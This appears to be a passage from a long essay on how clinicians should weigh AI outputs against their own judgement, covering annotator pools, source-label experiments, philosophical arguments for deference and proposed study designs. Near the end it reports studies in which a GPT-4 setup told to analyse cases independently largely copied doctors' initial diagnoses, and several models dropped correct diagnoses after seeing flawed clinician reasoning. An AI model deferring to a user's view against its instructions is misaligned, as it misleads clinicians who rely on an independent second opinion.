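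weight of evidence = Pr(both report a cleft, given a cleft) ÷ Pr(both report a cleft, given no cleft)

Suppose an expert reports a cleft on 80% of scans that show one and on 20% of scans that don't. One such report has a weight of 4 (80% divided by 20%), which turns even odds into a probability of 80%. Two independent reports of a cleft have a combined weight of 16, which raises the probability to 94%. If the second expert always repeats the first, the weight stays at 4. If the second expert repeats the first's report half the time and otherwise judges alone, the weight is 6 and the probability is 86%. A partly independent second report still adds evidence, as Goldman accepts, but here it adds much less than a simple count of experts would suggest.

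The blind marking in Howard and colleagues' test rules out copying, but common training could still produce agreement. This could affect the program too. If it learned from the consultants who taught the trainee's supervisor, its agreement with the supervisor is weaker evidence than agreement between two judges who trained separately.

Pooling had mixed results in a radiotherapy study, *E pluribus unum* (Lin, Wahid and colleagues, 2023). Before treatment, doctors outline the tumour and the organs around it on a scan. In the study, 221 participants drew these outlines for one or more of five patients. The researchers counted participants as experts if they had helped write national guidelines or had a similar reputation in the disease concerned. They called everyone else a non-expert, although most of these people were practising radiation oncologists with much more training in the task than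 a beginner.

An algorithm merged the outlines within each group, giving more weight to those it estimated to be more reliable. Lin and colleagues then asked whether the merged non-expert outline overlapped with the merged expert outline at least as much as two individual experts' outlines typically overlapped with each other. For most regions, two to five non-experts were enough to meet this standard. The standard was fairly lenient because merging removes individual quirks, so two merged outlines should overlap more than two individual ones even if one group is somewhat less skilled.

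In seven of the 28 regions, agreement with the experts peaked and then fell as more non-experts joined, sometimes to below the standard. For a patient with head and neck cancer, the non-experts included too much tissue in the high-risk area around the tumour, probably because they were unsure where it ended. Adding more people with the same tendency reinforced the error in the combined outline.

Lin and colleagues also divided the non-experts into thirds by how well their outlines matched the experts' overall. The best third's merged outlines met the standard in all 11 head and neck regions, and the worst third's in seven. The ranking used the same expert outlines as the test, which gave the best third a built-in advantage. In the breast cancer case, all three groups' merged outlines met the standard in every region. Merging many outlines could therefore make up for limited skill in the breast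 case, but not in parts of the head and neck.

### From the pool to the program

None of the experts in the annotation pool has seen the trainee's image. Averaging and Condorcet's theorem both concern many opinions on the same question, but the model's estimate of 48 is extrapolated from experts' labels for other patients' hearts.

The experts did not pool their opinions on this program's training pictures, since only one of them labelled each. Yet the network came closer to the experts' consensus than individual experts did. Across pictures of the ventricle at its widest and narrowest, its measurements had a standard deviation of 3.5 millimetres around the consensus, compared with 4.4 for individual experts. This is probably because nothing in a picture predicts one expert's random slip, so the network could learn only something like the experts' average way of placing the marks. The trainee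 is therefore partly right about the result, despite being wrong about how the labelling worked. Such training does not remove a habit the experts share, because the habit recurs from picture to picture.

When experts disagree systematically, the program may have no consensus to learn. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used grades from 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital, who had each graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from elsewhere. The average agreement between two models was a kappa of 0.255, much closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Two doctors using different models would often get different grades for the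 same patient, even though a senior specialist had labelled each model's training data.

Combining the grades of all 11 consultants did not solve the problem. The researchers tested whether a model gave an A in the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and an E in the last hour before a patient died. A model trained on the majority grade of all 11 consultants was right about 25% of the time. A model trained on the majority grade of only the consultants whose grading a model could reproduce well was right about 44% of the time.

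Part of this gap came from the scoring, which counted every B, C or D as wrong. When Sylolypavan and colleagues averaged predictions over five hours and accepted less extreme grades, the selective vote was only slightly better. Sixty records are also very few for training a model.

A consultant whose grades a model can reproduce is consistent, but may still be wrong. Two of the most predictable consultants used the scale very differently, one giving a C to 3% of the records and the other to 37%. Their models agreed only slightly more than the average pair (0.27). Either at least one of these consultants was consistently wrong, or the scale has no single correct answer for many patients.

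A program can also be wrong about a patient whom all its labellers would have judged correctly. Howard and colleagues took their training and test pictures from the same seven laboratories, so the results don't show how the network would perform with other equipment or on kinds of heart that those laboratories rarely see. If the trainee's patient has an unusual ventricle, the program may fail because the training set had no similar picture. Experts are seldom wrong together, but that doesn't prevent this kind of failure, which comes from missing pictures rather than wrong labels.

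To compare the 48 with the 54, the trainee needs to know how accurate the program is on pictures like this one. Good test results would already reflect any benefit from having many labellers, so knowing how many there were would add little. That number is mainly useful to someone who hasn't seen any results, which is probably true of most trainees.

### Experts and machines as cues

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken proposed the heuristic-systematic model of persuasion in 1980. According to this model, people sometimes examine the content of a message and sometimes rely on simple rules about its source, such as "experts can be trusted" or "if most people agree, they are probably right". They examine the content more when the matter is important to them and they have the time and knowledge, and they stop once they feel confident enough. They can also examine the content and use these rules at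 the same time, in which case trust in the source may affect how they interpret the evidence. A trainee with many patients and little experience of ventricles is likely to use such rules, and both apply when the trainee is told that many experts labelled the data.

S. Shyam Sundar, who studies the psychology of media, describes a different rule, the machine heuristic, which is the belief that machines are more accurate and objective than people and free of their biases. It can lead a trainee to accept the same 48 because it came from a machine rather than a person, not because the trainee trusts the people who annotated the data. Emphasising that people labelled the training data should therefore increase trust based on the annotators and might reduce trust based on the machine heuristic.

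If clinicians rely on cues like these, those who enjoy thinking hard should rely on them less. But *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that dermatologists' "need for cognition", a measure of this trait, had no significant influence on their trust in an AI or their reliance on it. The AI gave only a classification, with no explanation, so its advice may have contained too little for extra thought to be useful.

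### When only the named source changes

Experimenters can test the effect of the source directly by giving everyone the same advice and changing only who it is said to come from. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do as AI say* with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays and saw advice for each one, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the doctors were told it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

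The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The label made no significant difference to the other doctors' ratings. Those doctors were also less able to recognise bad advice, rating inaccurate advice only 0.4 points lower than accurate advice, while the radiologists rated it one point lower.

The label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not lead them to use it differently. The accuracy of the advice mattered far more. Radiologists did about 40% better when the advice was accurate than when it was inaccurate, and the other doctors did about 38% better.

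This result has at least two explanations. The doctors may have ignored the source because they were judging the content, or they may have deferred equally to the AI and the radiologist. The large effect of inaccurate advice fits deference better, but without initial judgements, as in the ChatGPT trial, we cannot rule out missed errors. Among the non-radiologists, 42% got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong, compared with 28% of the radiologists. As with the "deferential" label in the skin experiments, weak readers could easily get both cases wrong while ignoring the advice.

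The experiment also wasn't precise enough to rule out a moderate effect of the label. Since neither label mentioned an annotation pool, the doctors may have assumed that the AI was backed by experts too.

Gaube and colleagues' 2023 experiment used only correct advice, so higher accuracy meant more doctors had accepted it (or had found the answer themselves). Overall, doctors were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. The difference was about 4% for non-radiologists and 3% for radiologists, and neither was statistically significant by itself. According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the detailed results do not support this, since the estimated difference was 0.03 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.77).

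Some of the advice came with a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis when there was no mark, but multiplied them by only about 1.2 when there was one. We would expect this pattern if doctors relied on the source mainly when they had nothing to check, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, came closer to showing clinicians an actual crowd. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For some patients the doctors saw what other doctors had prescribed, for others an AI's suggestion, with or without an explanation, and for the rest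 neither.

On average, doctors' fluid doses shifted by 70 millilitres an hour after they saw their peers' doses and by 90 after they saw the AI's, compared with doses chosen without any suggestion. Only the shifts with the AI were statistically significant. This does not mean that the doctors trusted the AI more, because the two sources suggested different doses. Their peers' doses were probably close to what they would have prescribed anyway, leaving less room for a shift. The doctors could also see how widely their peers' doses varied, whereas the AI gave a single figure with no range. A program's output can similarly hide disagreement among its labellers.

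Doctors in training rated the idea of seeing both sources together as more useful than consultants did (2.98 against 2.39 out of 5). But the AI in this study was trained on the records of 17,083 patients, without the usual kind of annotation pool, so the experiment cannot show whether such a pool inspires trust.

### The reasons clinicians give

In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 people who look for melanoma, most of whom had used AI tools. One general practitioner, whose reasoning was much like the trainee's, compared the AI to another person in the room and added, "It's actually swarm intelligence." Yet the same doctor complained that AI could not put a lesion into the context of the patient, and called it a useful tool for an intelligent doctor who knows its limitations. A doctor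 can evidently believe in swarm intelligence without deferring to it. A dermatologist in the same study thought of the AI as perhaps a less expert colleague.

Experienced melanographers, who photograph skin to screen it for cancer, told Partridge and colleagues that newcomers relied heavily on the AI. One melanographer recalled relying on it most when starting out. None of these accounts shows that the newcomers considered who had labelled the data.

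Other clinicians mention the amount of data more than the number of people who labelled it. In *Prioritizing Trust in Podiatrists' Preference for AI in Supportive Roles* (2025), one podiatrist would not trust a system trained on three examples but thought that after 300,000 "you really know better". Another wanted the people who set up the system to be specialists. These are different safeguards, because more pictures help a program average out random errors but reinforce any mistake that every label contains.

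The eight obstetricians and five midwives interviewed for *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou, 2024) were more demanding. None of them had used the program they were considering, which would interpret recordings of a baby's heartbeat during labour. Most did not mind whether a company or a university had built it, as long as it worked. They wanted to know how often it missed babies in danger, how many recordings it had processed and which patients the researchers had studied. A cardiologist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) similarly wanted proof that a system worked safely in the hospital's own patients. The inference from the annotation pool lacks the evidence about performance that these clinicians want.

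Some clinicians rely on a crowd of colleagues when deciding whether to trust AI. In *Patient and dental practitioner acceptance of artificial intelligence in dental care* (2026), a survey in Saudi Arabia, half of the dental practitioners named peer recommendations as the main influence on their trust in AI, and only 5.6% named scientific evidence. The percentages are all multiples of one-eighteenth, so as few as 18 practitioners may have responded. Goldman's argument applies here too, because ten colleagues who adopted a tool on each other's recommendation provide little more evidence than one.

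People's stated reasons may not be the ones that influence their decisions. The radiologists in the 2021 X-ray experiment thought less of AI advice but used it just as much, and Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors considered the AI's explanations and how closely they followed its suggestions. Interviews show that clinicians can see the number of experts or cases as a reason for trust, but not how often that reason decides a disagreement.

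No published experiment appears to have varied what clinicians believe about the number or expertise of the people who labelled the training data. The closest study, *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023), tested lay people. Its 430 participants used a website that supposedly recognised emotions in photographs of faces. Everyone read that more than 500 people had helped to label nearly 10,000 pictures. The researchers varied whether the sample labels on display were accurate, whether participants watched someone else label pictures or could do so themselves, and whether the system later showed racial bias.

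Accurate labels made the training data seem more credible, which increased trust in the system, but not when it showed bias. People seem to care about labelling when they can see examples of it. All participants read the same figure of 500, so we cannot tell from the study whether a larger crowd would have persuaded them more. The labellers were volunteers rather than experts, and Chen and Sundar expected people to trust "the crowd" less than they trusted themselves.

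The only test with clinicians is a broader one, of how much they are told about a tool. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, gave 420 American physicians either more or less information about an imaginary decision support tool. The amount of information did not significantly affect their confidence in their decisions or how effective they judged the tool to be. In an earlier study by the same team, a slightly more detailed description made patients more comfortable with such a tool.

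## When deferring is reasonable

A trainee who copies the program's figure of 48 into the report without looking at the picture may be making a sound decision. If the program is more accurate than the trainee on pictures of this kind, and the trainee has no evidence about this picture that shows which of them is right, then entering the program's figure whenever they disagree will give more correct answers than entering the trainee's own.

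The philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar argument about authorities in general. Lackey (2018) calls it the Track Record Argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose people know that an adviser errs less often than they do, and give the adviser's view some extra weight. They err only as often as the adviser when the extra weight decides the matter, but as often as before when they still overrule the adviser. They can match the adviser's accuracy only by following the advice every time.

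Linda Zagzebski supports her pre-emption thesis with experiments on guessing which light will flash. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats learn to always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A clinician who occasionally rejects a good program's outputs on a whim loses accuracy in the same way.

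The first premise is about "pictures of this kind", so an overall accuracy figure may not establish it. For example, a novice using the intensive care program described earlier could reasonably accept every report of a weak heart and still question the normal results. Lack and colleagues warn that people tend to infer broader competence from a system's performance on a narrow task. They consider reliance on a tool legitimate if the user understands what it can and cannot do, but many juniors have never been told where a program fails.

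### What the clinician might know about the case

Raz states the second premise openly: his argument assumes that no other relevant information is available. The trainee's 54 does not count as other information, because the comparison of accuracy has already taken it into account. If a task has two possible answers, and the clinician (H) and the machine (M) make independent errors, then in a disagreement:

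odds that the machine is right = [M × (1 − H)] ÷ [H × (1 − M)]

When a clinician who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a machine that is right 85% of the time, the odds are about 2.4 to 1 in the machine's favour. To justify keeping their own answer, the clinician needs further evidence that favours it by a factor of more than 2.4. For a novice who is right 55% of the time and a machine that is right 95% of the time, the factor is about 15.5, and a vague sense that something is off will rarely be evidence that strong.

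Clinicians can get some of this evidence from knowing when they are unsure. In the earlier example, that was enough to beat copying by 2.5 percentage points. They may get more from a second look at the case, because recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. A student who would never have thought of a rare disease may see at once that it explains the rash and the fever. This helps less with measurement, but a trainee who cannot place a mark accurately may still notice that a mark in the middle of the chamber is wrong.

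In a rough comparison using data from Berger and colleagues, seeing the machine's answer gave no visible advantage in judging whether it was right. People who saw the answer and disagreed with it discriminated only slightly between right and wrong outputs, with a d′ of about 0.43. Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had seen neither answer, settled the disagreement. This person would side with the machine 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.48. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the people who saw the machine's answer had already committed to the opposite one. Most of them were also lay people, and many had only a bare label or a probability to check.

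Clinicians may also know things that nobody gave the machine. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs, because the patient looks stable and is worried about bleeding after a bad experience with blood thinners. The program may have had only the scan and the medical record.

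The doctor in this example is experienced. A junior at the bedside would hear the same worries but may not know how much weight to give them. Pozzi and colleagues also point out that both recommendations are cautious, since one guards against the clot and the other against bleeding. Clinical guidelines leave the choice open, so it is unclear what "the most correct answers" would mean here. The argument for deference is stronger for the ventricle, because its diameter does not depend on the patient's preferences.

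### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

For Zagzebski, an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book of the same name, describes a further condition, content-independence, meaning that if the authority had believed something else, the person would have had reason to believe that instead. A trainee who treated a program this way would defer to it whatever it advised. Zagzebski considers such deference justified when people conscientiously judge that they will do better by believing the authority than by working the matter out themselves. According to Baril, she counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities. Lack and colleagues disagree, because trust in an instrument depends on its design and calibration.

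Lackey argues that expert testimony, however strong, is always one more piece of evidence to weigh. In an example from Zagzebski, a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski accepts that such advice can show that the doctor is no longer an authority. Lackey replies that patients have to compare the advice with what they already know to notice that it is absurd, and that this comparison is weighing. She also proposes following the authority except when what it says is highly doubtful, a policy with a better track record than constant obedience. A trainee who adopted this policy would accept most of the program's figures and reject those where a mark is plainly on the valve.

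Suppose the trainee's measurement errors have a standard deviation of 7 millimetres, the program's have one of 3.5, and the two are unrelated. The most accurate combination gives the trainee's figure 20% of the weight and the program's 80%, so the trainee should enter about 49. The errors of this combination have a standard deviation of 3.1 millimetres, slightly better than the program alone. If the trainee averages the two figures equally and enters 51, the standard deviation rises to 3.9, which is worse than copying the program's figure. Weighing the two figures beats copying here only if the trainee's own figure gets less than 40% of the weight.

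Raz's argument therefore still applies to people who weigh evidence badly. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the machine's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight, and such people might do better to stop weighing evidence themselves. Weighing by a fixed formula is also not content evaluation, since the trainee could do it without looking at the picture again. Applying Lackey's exception for highly doubtful advice, however, does require the trainee to look again.

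### Disagreement in theory and in guidelines

Pozzi and colleagues distinguish three approaches to disagreements between clinicians and machines. The first is to defer, and Grote and Berens (2020) represent it in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence. Grote and Berens write that "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice" because several expert clinicians probably supplied the opinions used to train and validate the algorithm. Goldman's point about experts who do not judge independently applies to this inference from the annotation pool. But Grote and Berens add that without information on how the algorithm reached its answer, the dermatologist can hardly tell how much weight to give it.

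Legal and ethical guidelines mostly take the second approach and require that a person be able to overrule the machine. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules don't specify when overruling is justified. To illustrate the danger, they cite a rollercoaster accident at Alton Towers, where five people suffered serious injuries after someone overruled a computerised safety system.

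Kempt and Nagel (2022) favour the third approach, in which every disagreement goes to a second physician. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility as equals, unlike a doctor and a program. Pozzi and colleagues reply that a patient with a blood clot may not be able to wait, and that the second physician may recommend yet another treatment.

They conclude that no standard protocol suits all disagreements, and suggest that doctors respond to one by gathering more evidence, repeating a test or adjusting a dose. The doctor in their example might settle on a short course of blood thinners. Their advice is sensible for an experienced doctor with time to think, but a junior doctor with a list of patients needs to know what to do by default.

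Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who objected to the ChatGPT trial, offer more guidance. In their four-zone framework, the right response depends on how accurate the clinician is relative to the machine, and on whether the two make errors on the same cases. The invented figures below, for 100 scans with two possible answers each, show why both matter.

| Correct alone | Errors | Disagreements | Machine right in | Best fixed policy | Choosing perfectly |
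|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior 70, machine 90 | Overlap fully | 20 | 20 | Copy: 90 | 90 |
| Junior 70, machine 90 | No overlap | 40 | 30 | Copy: 90 | 100 |
| Both 80 | Overlap fully | 0 | – | Either: 80 | 80 |
| Both 80 | No overlap | 40 | 20 | Either: 80 | 100 |
| Junior 90, machine 70 | Overlap fully | 20 | 0 | Keep own: 90 | 90 |
| Junior 90, machine 70 | No overlap | 40 | 10 | Keep own: 90 | 100 |

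If the machine is better and the junior also misreads every scan it misreads, the junior is wrong in every disagreement, so checking the output takes time and cannot improve the result. If their errors don't overlap, copying the machine is still better than ignoring it, but a junior who could tell good outputs from bad ones would get up to ten more answers right than one who copies. Most real tasks fall between these extremes. Juniors can only guess where their own task falls until someone tests it, which a hospital could do by having them read a set of cases without the machine.

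When a doctor and a machine tend to make the same errors, they can also agree on a wrong answer, which no policy for handling disagreements will catch. Pozzi and colleagues mention the term "false confirmation" for these cases, in which the machine strengthens the doctor's mistaken belief.

### Doctors who make a better system worse

In the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that doctors may soon lower the quality of care by supervising AI. They say AI already matches or outperforms doctors at five kinds of mental work, including diagnosis and choosing tests. They expect that once AI is consistently better than doctors, it will also be better than doctors and AI working together.

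Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence used by Emanuel and his co-authors. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, people working with AI did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results significantly worse than the AI's own. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors blame people's reluctance to accept advice from algorithms, which they say is greatest among highly trained experts, and the loss of skill that comes with relying on AI. Two of the four have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

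A doctor's review can do more harm than good when the doctor sees errors that are not there, as in the earlier example. Fewer such mistakes are needed as the machine improves. If a machine is right in 95% of cases and a doctor catches half of its errors, the review does net harm once the doctor wrongly overrules more than about 2.6% of the correct outputs. If the machine is right in 99% of cases and the doctor still catches half of its errors, the limit is about 0.5%.

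A junior who always copied the machine could not lower its accuracy. The harm in the JAMA argument comes from doctors who reject good advice, so the argument supports deference as long as doctors remain involved. It also makes a deferring doctor look superfluous. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly notes that if people would do best on a task by always following the AI, it is unclear why a person should be involved, apart from ethical and legal considerations.

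Some replies to the essay concern responsibility. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. According to a synopsis by epocrates, a medical reference service, the essay acknowledges that regulation and liability assume a human is supervising.

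Lackey gives a reason why this supervision should involve understanding. She describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague told her so, without giving her the test results or any reasons. The oncologist may well know that the diagnosis is right, but she cannot answer the patient's questions, and Lackey thinks an expert should not flatly assert something on that basis. A trainee who signs for a figure of 48 without looking is in a similar position. This is a good reason to state in the report that the program made the measurement, but not a reason to enter 54 instead.

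A second reply is that someone has to catch the machine's errors. AHRQ's caution about unreliable reviewers applies here, since a junior who copies every figure provides no oversight. If the program became less accurate after the hospital bought new scanners, so would the juniors' reports. But a junior who cannot recognise the errors would not catch them by trying harder. Having someone who can measure a ventricle regularly check a sample of cases would probably protect patients better.

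In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji questions whether better performance on tests means better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, in which a decision support system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The JAMA essay gives a favourable example, a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Neither trial settles whether AI improves care in other tasks, but Ranji's objection applies to the first premise of the argument for deference, which compares accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

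A junior who always defers also risks the never-skilling described earlier, so the policy that gives the most correct answers this year may not be the best one over a career. Lackey similarly warns that people who rely wholly on an authority may stop gathering their own evidence, which leaves them with little to go on if the authority turns out to be unreliable. Berger and colleagues cite early studies from education in which students learned less when they used AI in place of their own effort, but benefited when they attempted a problem themselves first.

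Hospitals can therefore vary whether the AI or the doctor goes first. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* gives the example of a trauma centre where the AI reads chest X-rays first overnight, while the doctor goes first when residents are being taught. A trainee can also measure the ventricle, enter the program's figure in the report, and then work out why the two measurements differed. Trainees have a reason to form their own judgement first, because they need to learn, but the patient's report does not have to depend on that judgement.

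### Combining answers by rule

All of this assumes that a clinician sees the machine's answer and decides what to do with it. Berger and colleagues propose removing that decision. A clinician and a machine judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second clinician who has seen neither answer judges the case, and that judgement is final. With two possible answers, this is a majority vote of two clinicians and a machine, so at least one clinician has always chosen the final answer.

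Berger and colleagues tested this rule on existing data rather than in a clinic. They took the judgements that people had made without advice in ten datasets and applied the rule to every possible pair. The rule was more accurate than people with advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. For the 11 non-expert endoscopists in the colonoscopy study, the gain was only 1.1 points, which could be chance, and a quarter of the cases needed a second person.

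The rule does well because people who have not seen the machine's answer are much more willing to side with it than people who have already contradicted it. Compared with people with advice, the rule was about 10 points more accurate when the machine was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The machines were right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. With a less accurate machine, or one whose errors did more harm, the losses could outweigh the gains.

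Whether the rule beats copying depends on the second clinician. If both clinicians are right 70% of the time, the machine 85% of the time, and their errors are independent:

accuracy = (0.7 × 0.85) + (0.7 × 0.15 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.85 × 0.7) = 84.7%

This is no better than copying the machine. If a senior who is right 85% of the time settles the disagreements instead, accuracy rises to 90.1%, and the senior reads only 36% of the scans. Berger and colleagues also suggest using the most skilled people as tiebreakers. Many departments already send difficult cases to a senior, but the senior usually hears what the junior and the program concluded, which removes the independence the calculation assumes.

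Other ways of combining judgments can also benefit from a less accurate judge. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combining one physician's list of possible diagnoses with a language model's list was more accurate than the model alone for every model tested, although the average physician was less accurate than most of the models. The physicians and the models tended to make different mistakes. This qualifies the JAMA argument, whose evidence on teams comes largely from experiments in which people made the final decision. Doctors who reduce accuracy by correcting a machine's answer may still increase it if their independent opinions are combined with the machine's.

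A junior in an ordinary clinic rarely has such a rule and must decide alone. Evidence that juniors defer in this situation does not by itself show that they are making a mistake. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists may have accepted as many as 80% of the wrong suggestions. But the suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms (70%), and at the reported rates these radiologists graded only about 62% correctly, so they would have scored higher by copying every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists scored about 71% and would have gained nothing by copying. To decide whether the inexperienced radiologists trusted the system too much, we would also need to know how well they read mammograms without it and how much each kind of wrong grade harms a patient.

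## Experiments that would tell evaluation from deference

Inexperienced radiologists who accept most wrong suggestions may trust the system blindly, or they may study each mammogram and miss the errors. Repeating the same study with more radiologists would not show which, because a follow rate depends on what people notice in the mammogram, how sure they feel and how far they trust the system. To separate these influences, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others constant. Four proposed designs could do this. Researchers have run parts of the first two, but nobody appears to have run any of the four in full.

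### Protecting the first answers

These experiments need to establish what clinicians would think without the machine. The simplest way is to ask them before they see its output, but asking may change what they do next. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw a program's output together with the X-ray. The other eight gave a provisional answer before seeing the output and could then revise it.

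The eight changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the program disagreed. When the program flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% among the radiologists who saw the flag from the start. The radiologists who saw the output from the start agreed with it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. On findings where experts seldom disagree, they were slightly more accurate than the eight when the program was right (96% against 94%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With 19 participants, differences this small are uncertain.

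The way the program displayed its flags provides more telling evidence. A red triangle appeared beside a finding once the program's confidence reached 60%. Findings just below and just above that line should look much alike on the X-ray. Yet the radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of findings at 55 to 59% confidence and 48% of those at 60 to 65%. In the group that answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%, and since this group revised so little, most of that 15-point rise must come from the X-rays. The triangle therefore seems to explain about 13 points of the 28-point rise among radiologists who saw the output from the start.

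An experiment that asks for a first answer may thus find less deference than occurs in a clinic, although Xu and colleagues saw no clear effect of order on accuracy in their skin experiments. Researchers could ask for a first answer on only a random half of the cases. Alternatively, they could collect first answers weeks before showing the machine's advice and have a comparison group reread the cases without it, to account for opinions that would change anyway.

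Such changes seem to be rare within a single sitting, judging by the counts from Chanda and colleagues, who had no comparison group. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers, all in cases where the model was right. They corrected none of the 44 wrong answers where the model was also wrong. Of the 473 answers on which doctor and model were both right at first, only six became wrong.

When the machine is a chatbot, the clinician's first answer can also change the machine's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors, 39 of them residents, written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with the doctor's. Some doctors saw the model's analysis before answering and scored 85% on average. Others answered first, pasted their answers into the chat and then revised them. They scored 82%, up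 from 75% before they consulted the model. The 3-point difference could easily be chance, because the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

These scores don't show how the doctors used the advice, and for those who answered first, the advice was no longer independent of their own diagnoses. The model had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's views. Everett and colleagues checked whether it did so in 58 cases. All three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases when it had received them, and in 3% when it had not.

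The drift occurs in more than one model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on published case records. When given a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, 14 of the 21 became significantly less likely to include that diagnosis in their own lists. GPT-4o's inclusion rate fell by 29.8 percentage points, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting did not fall.

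In a study of deference, the machine's output has to be final before the clinician answers. Otherwise, the model may adopt the clinician's wrong diagnosis when it would have been right on its own. This turns a disagreement into an agreement, which removes a case the study needs and leaves a biased sample of disagreements. The protocol for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* met this requirement by showing physicians recommendations that the researchers had generated in advance.

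### A test with three options

Suppose a junior doctor looks at a picture of an eardrum and has to choose between fluid behind it, a perforation, and neither. The doctor answers "neither" (A), but the correct answer is fluid (B). The program then displays either "fluid" or "perforation" (C), chosen at random, with the same stated confidence in both cases. The doctor may then revise the first answer.

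The experiment would compare the follow rate for B with the follow rate for C by subtracting the second from the first. A doctor who defers to everything will follow both equally often, and so will one who follows when unsure, because the draw does not depend on how sure the doctor was. Only a doctor who compares the output with the eardrum should follow B more often.

A third option keeps self-doubt from being mistaken for evaluation, as it can be on two-answer tasks. The doctor is wrong in every case compared, so feeling unsure does not indicate whether the output is B or C.

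Other shortcuts could still look like evaluation. If fluid is much more common than perforation, a doctor might favour it without looking, so the set needs equal numbers of cases where fluid is the truth and perforation the false output, and cases where the reverse is true. A doctor may also have hesitated between A and B from the start, and accept B because it was already the second choice. This doctor has compared the output with an impression of the eardrum, but has not looked again. If the researchers asked at the outset for a probability for each of the three options, they could analyse these cases separately.

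The program also has to seem worth consulting. If the doctor is right on 60 of 100 pictures, and the program agrees on those and is right on half of the other 40, its overall accuracy is 80%, which is believable. The doctor should get no feedback during the test, or the pattern would soon become obvious.

If a doctor follows B and C equally often, the doctor may be deferring to the program, or may be checking carefully but unable to tell fluid from a perforation. A short extra test can separate these explanations. The doctor looks at new pictures of the same difficulty, without the program, and chooses which of two diagnoses fits each one better. A doctor who chooses correctly 80% of the time, but followed B and C equally often, had the skill to tell them apart and didn't use it. If the doctor does no better than chance, the equal follow rates show only a lack of skill.

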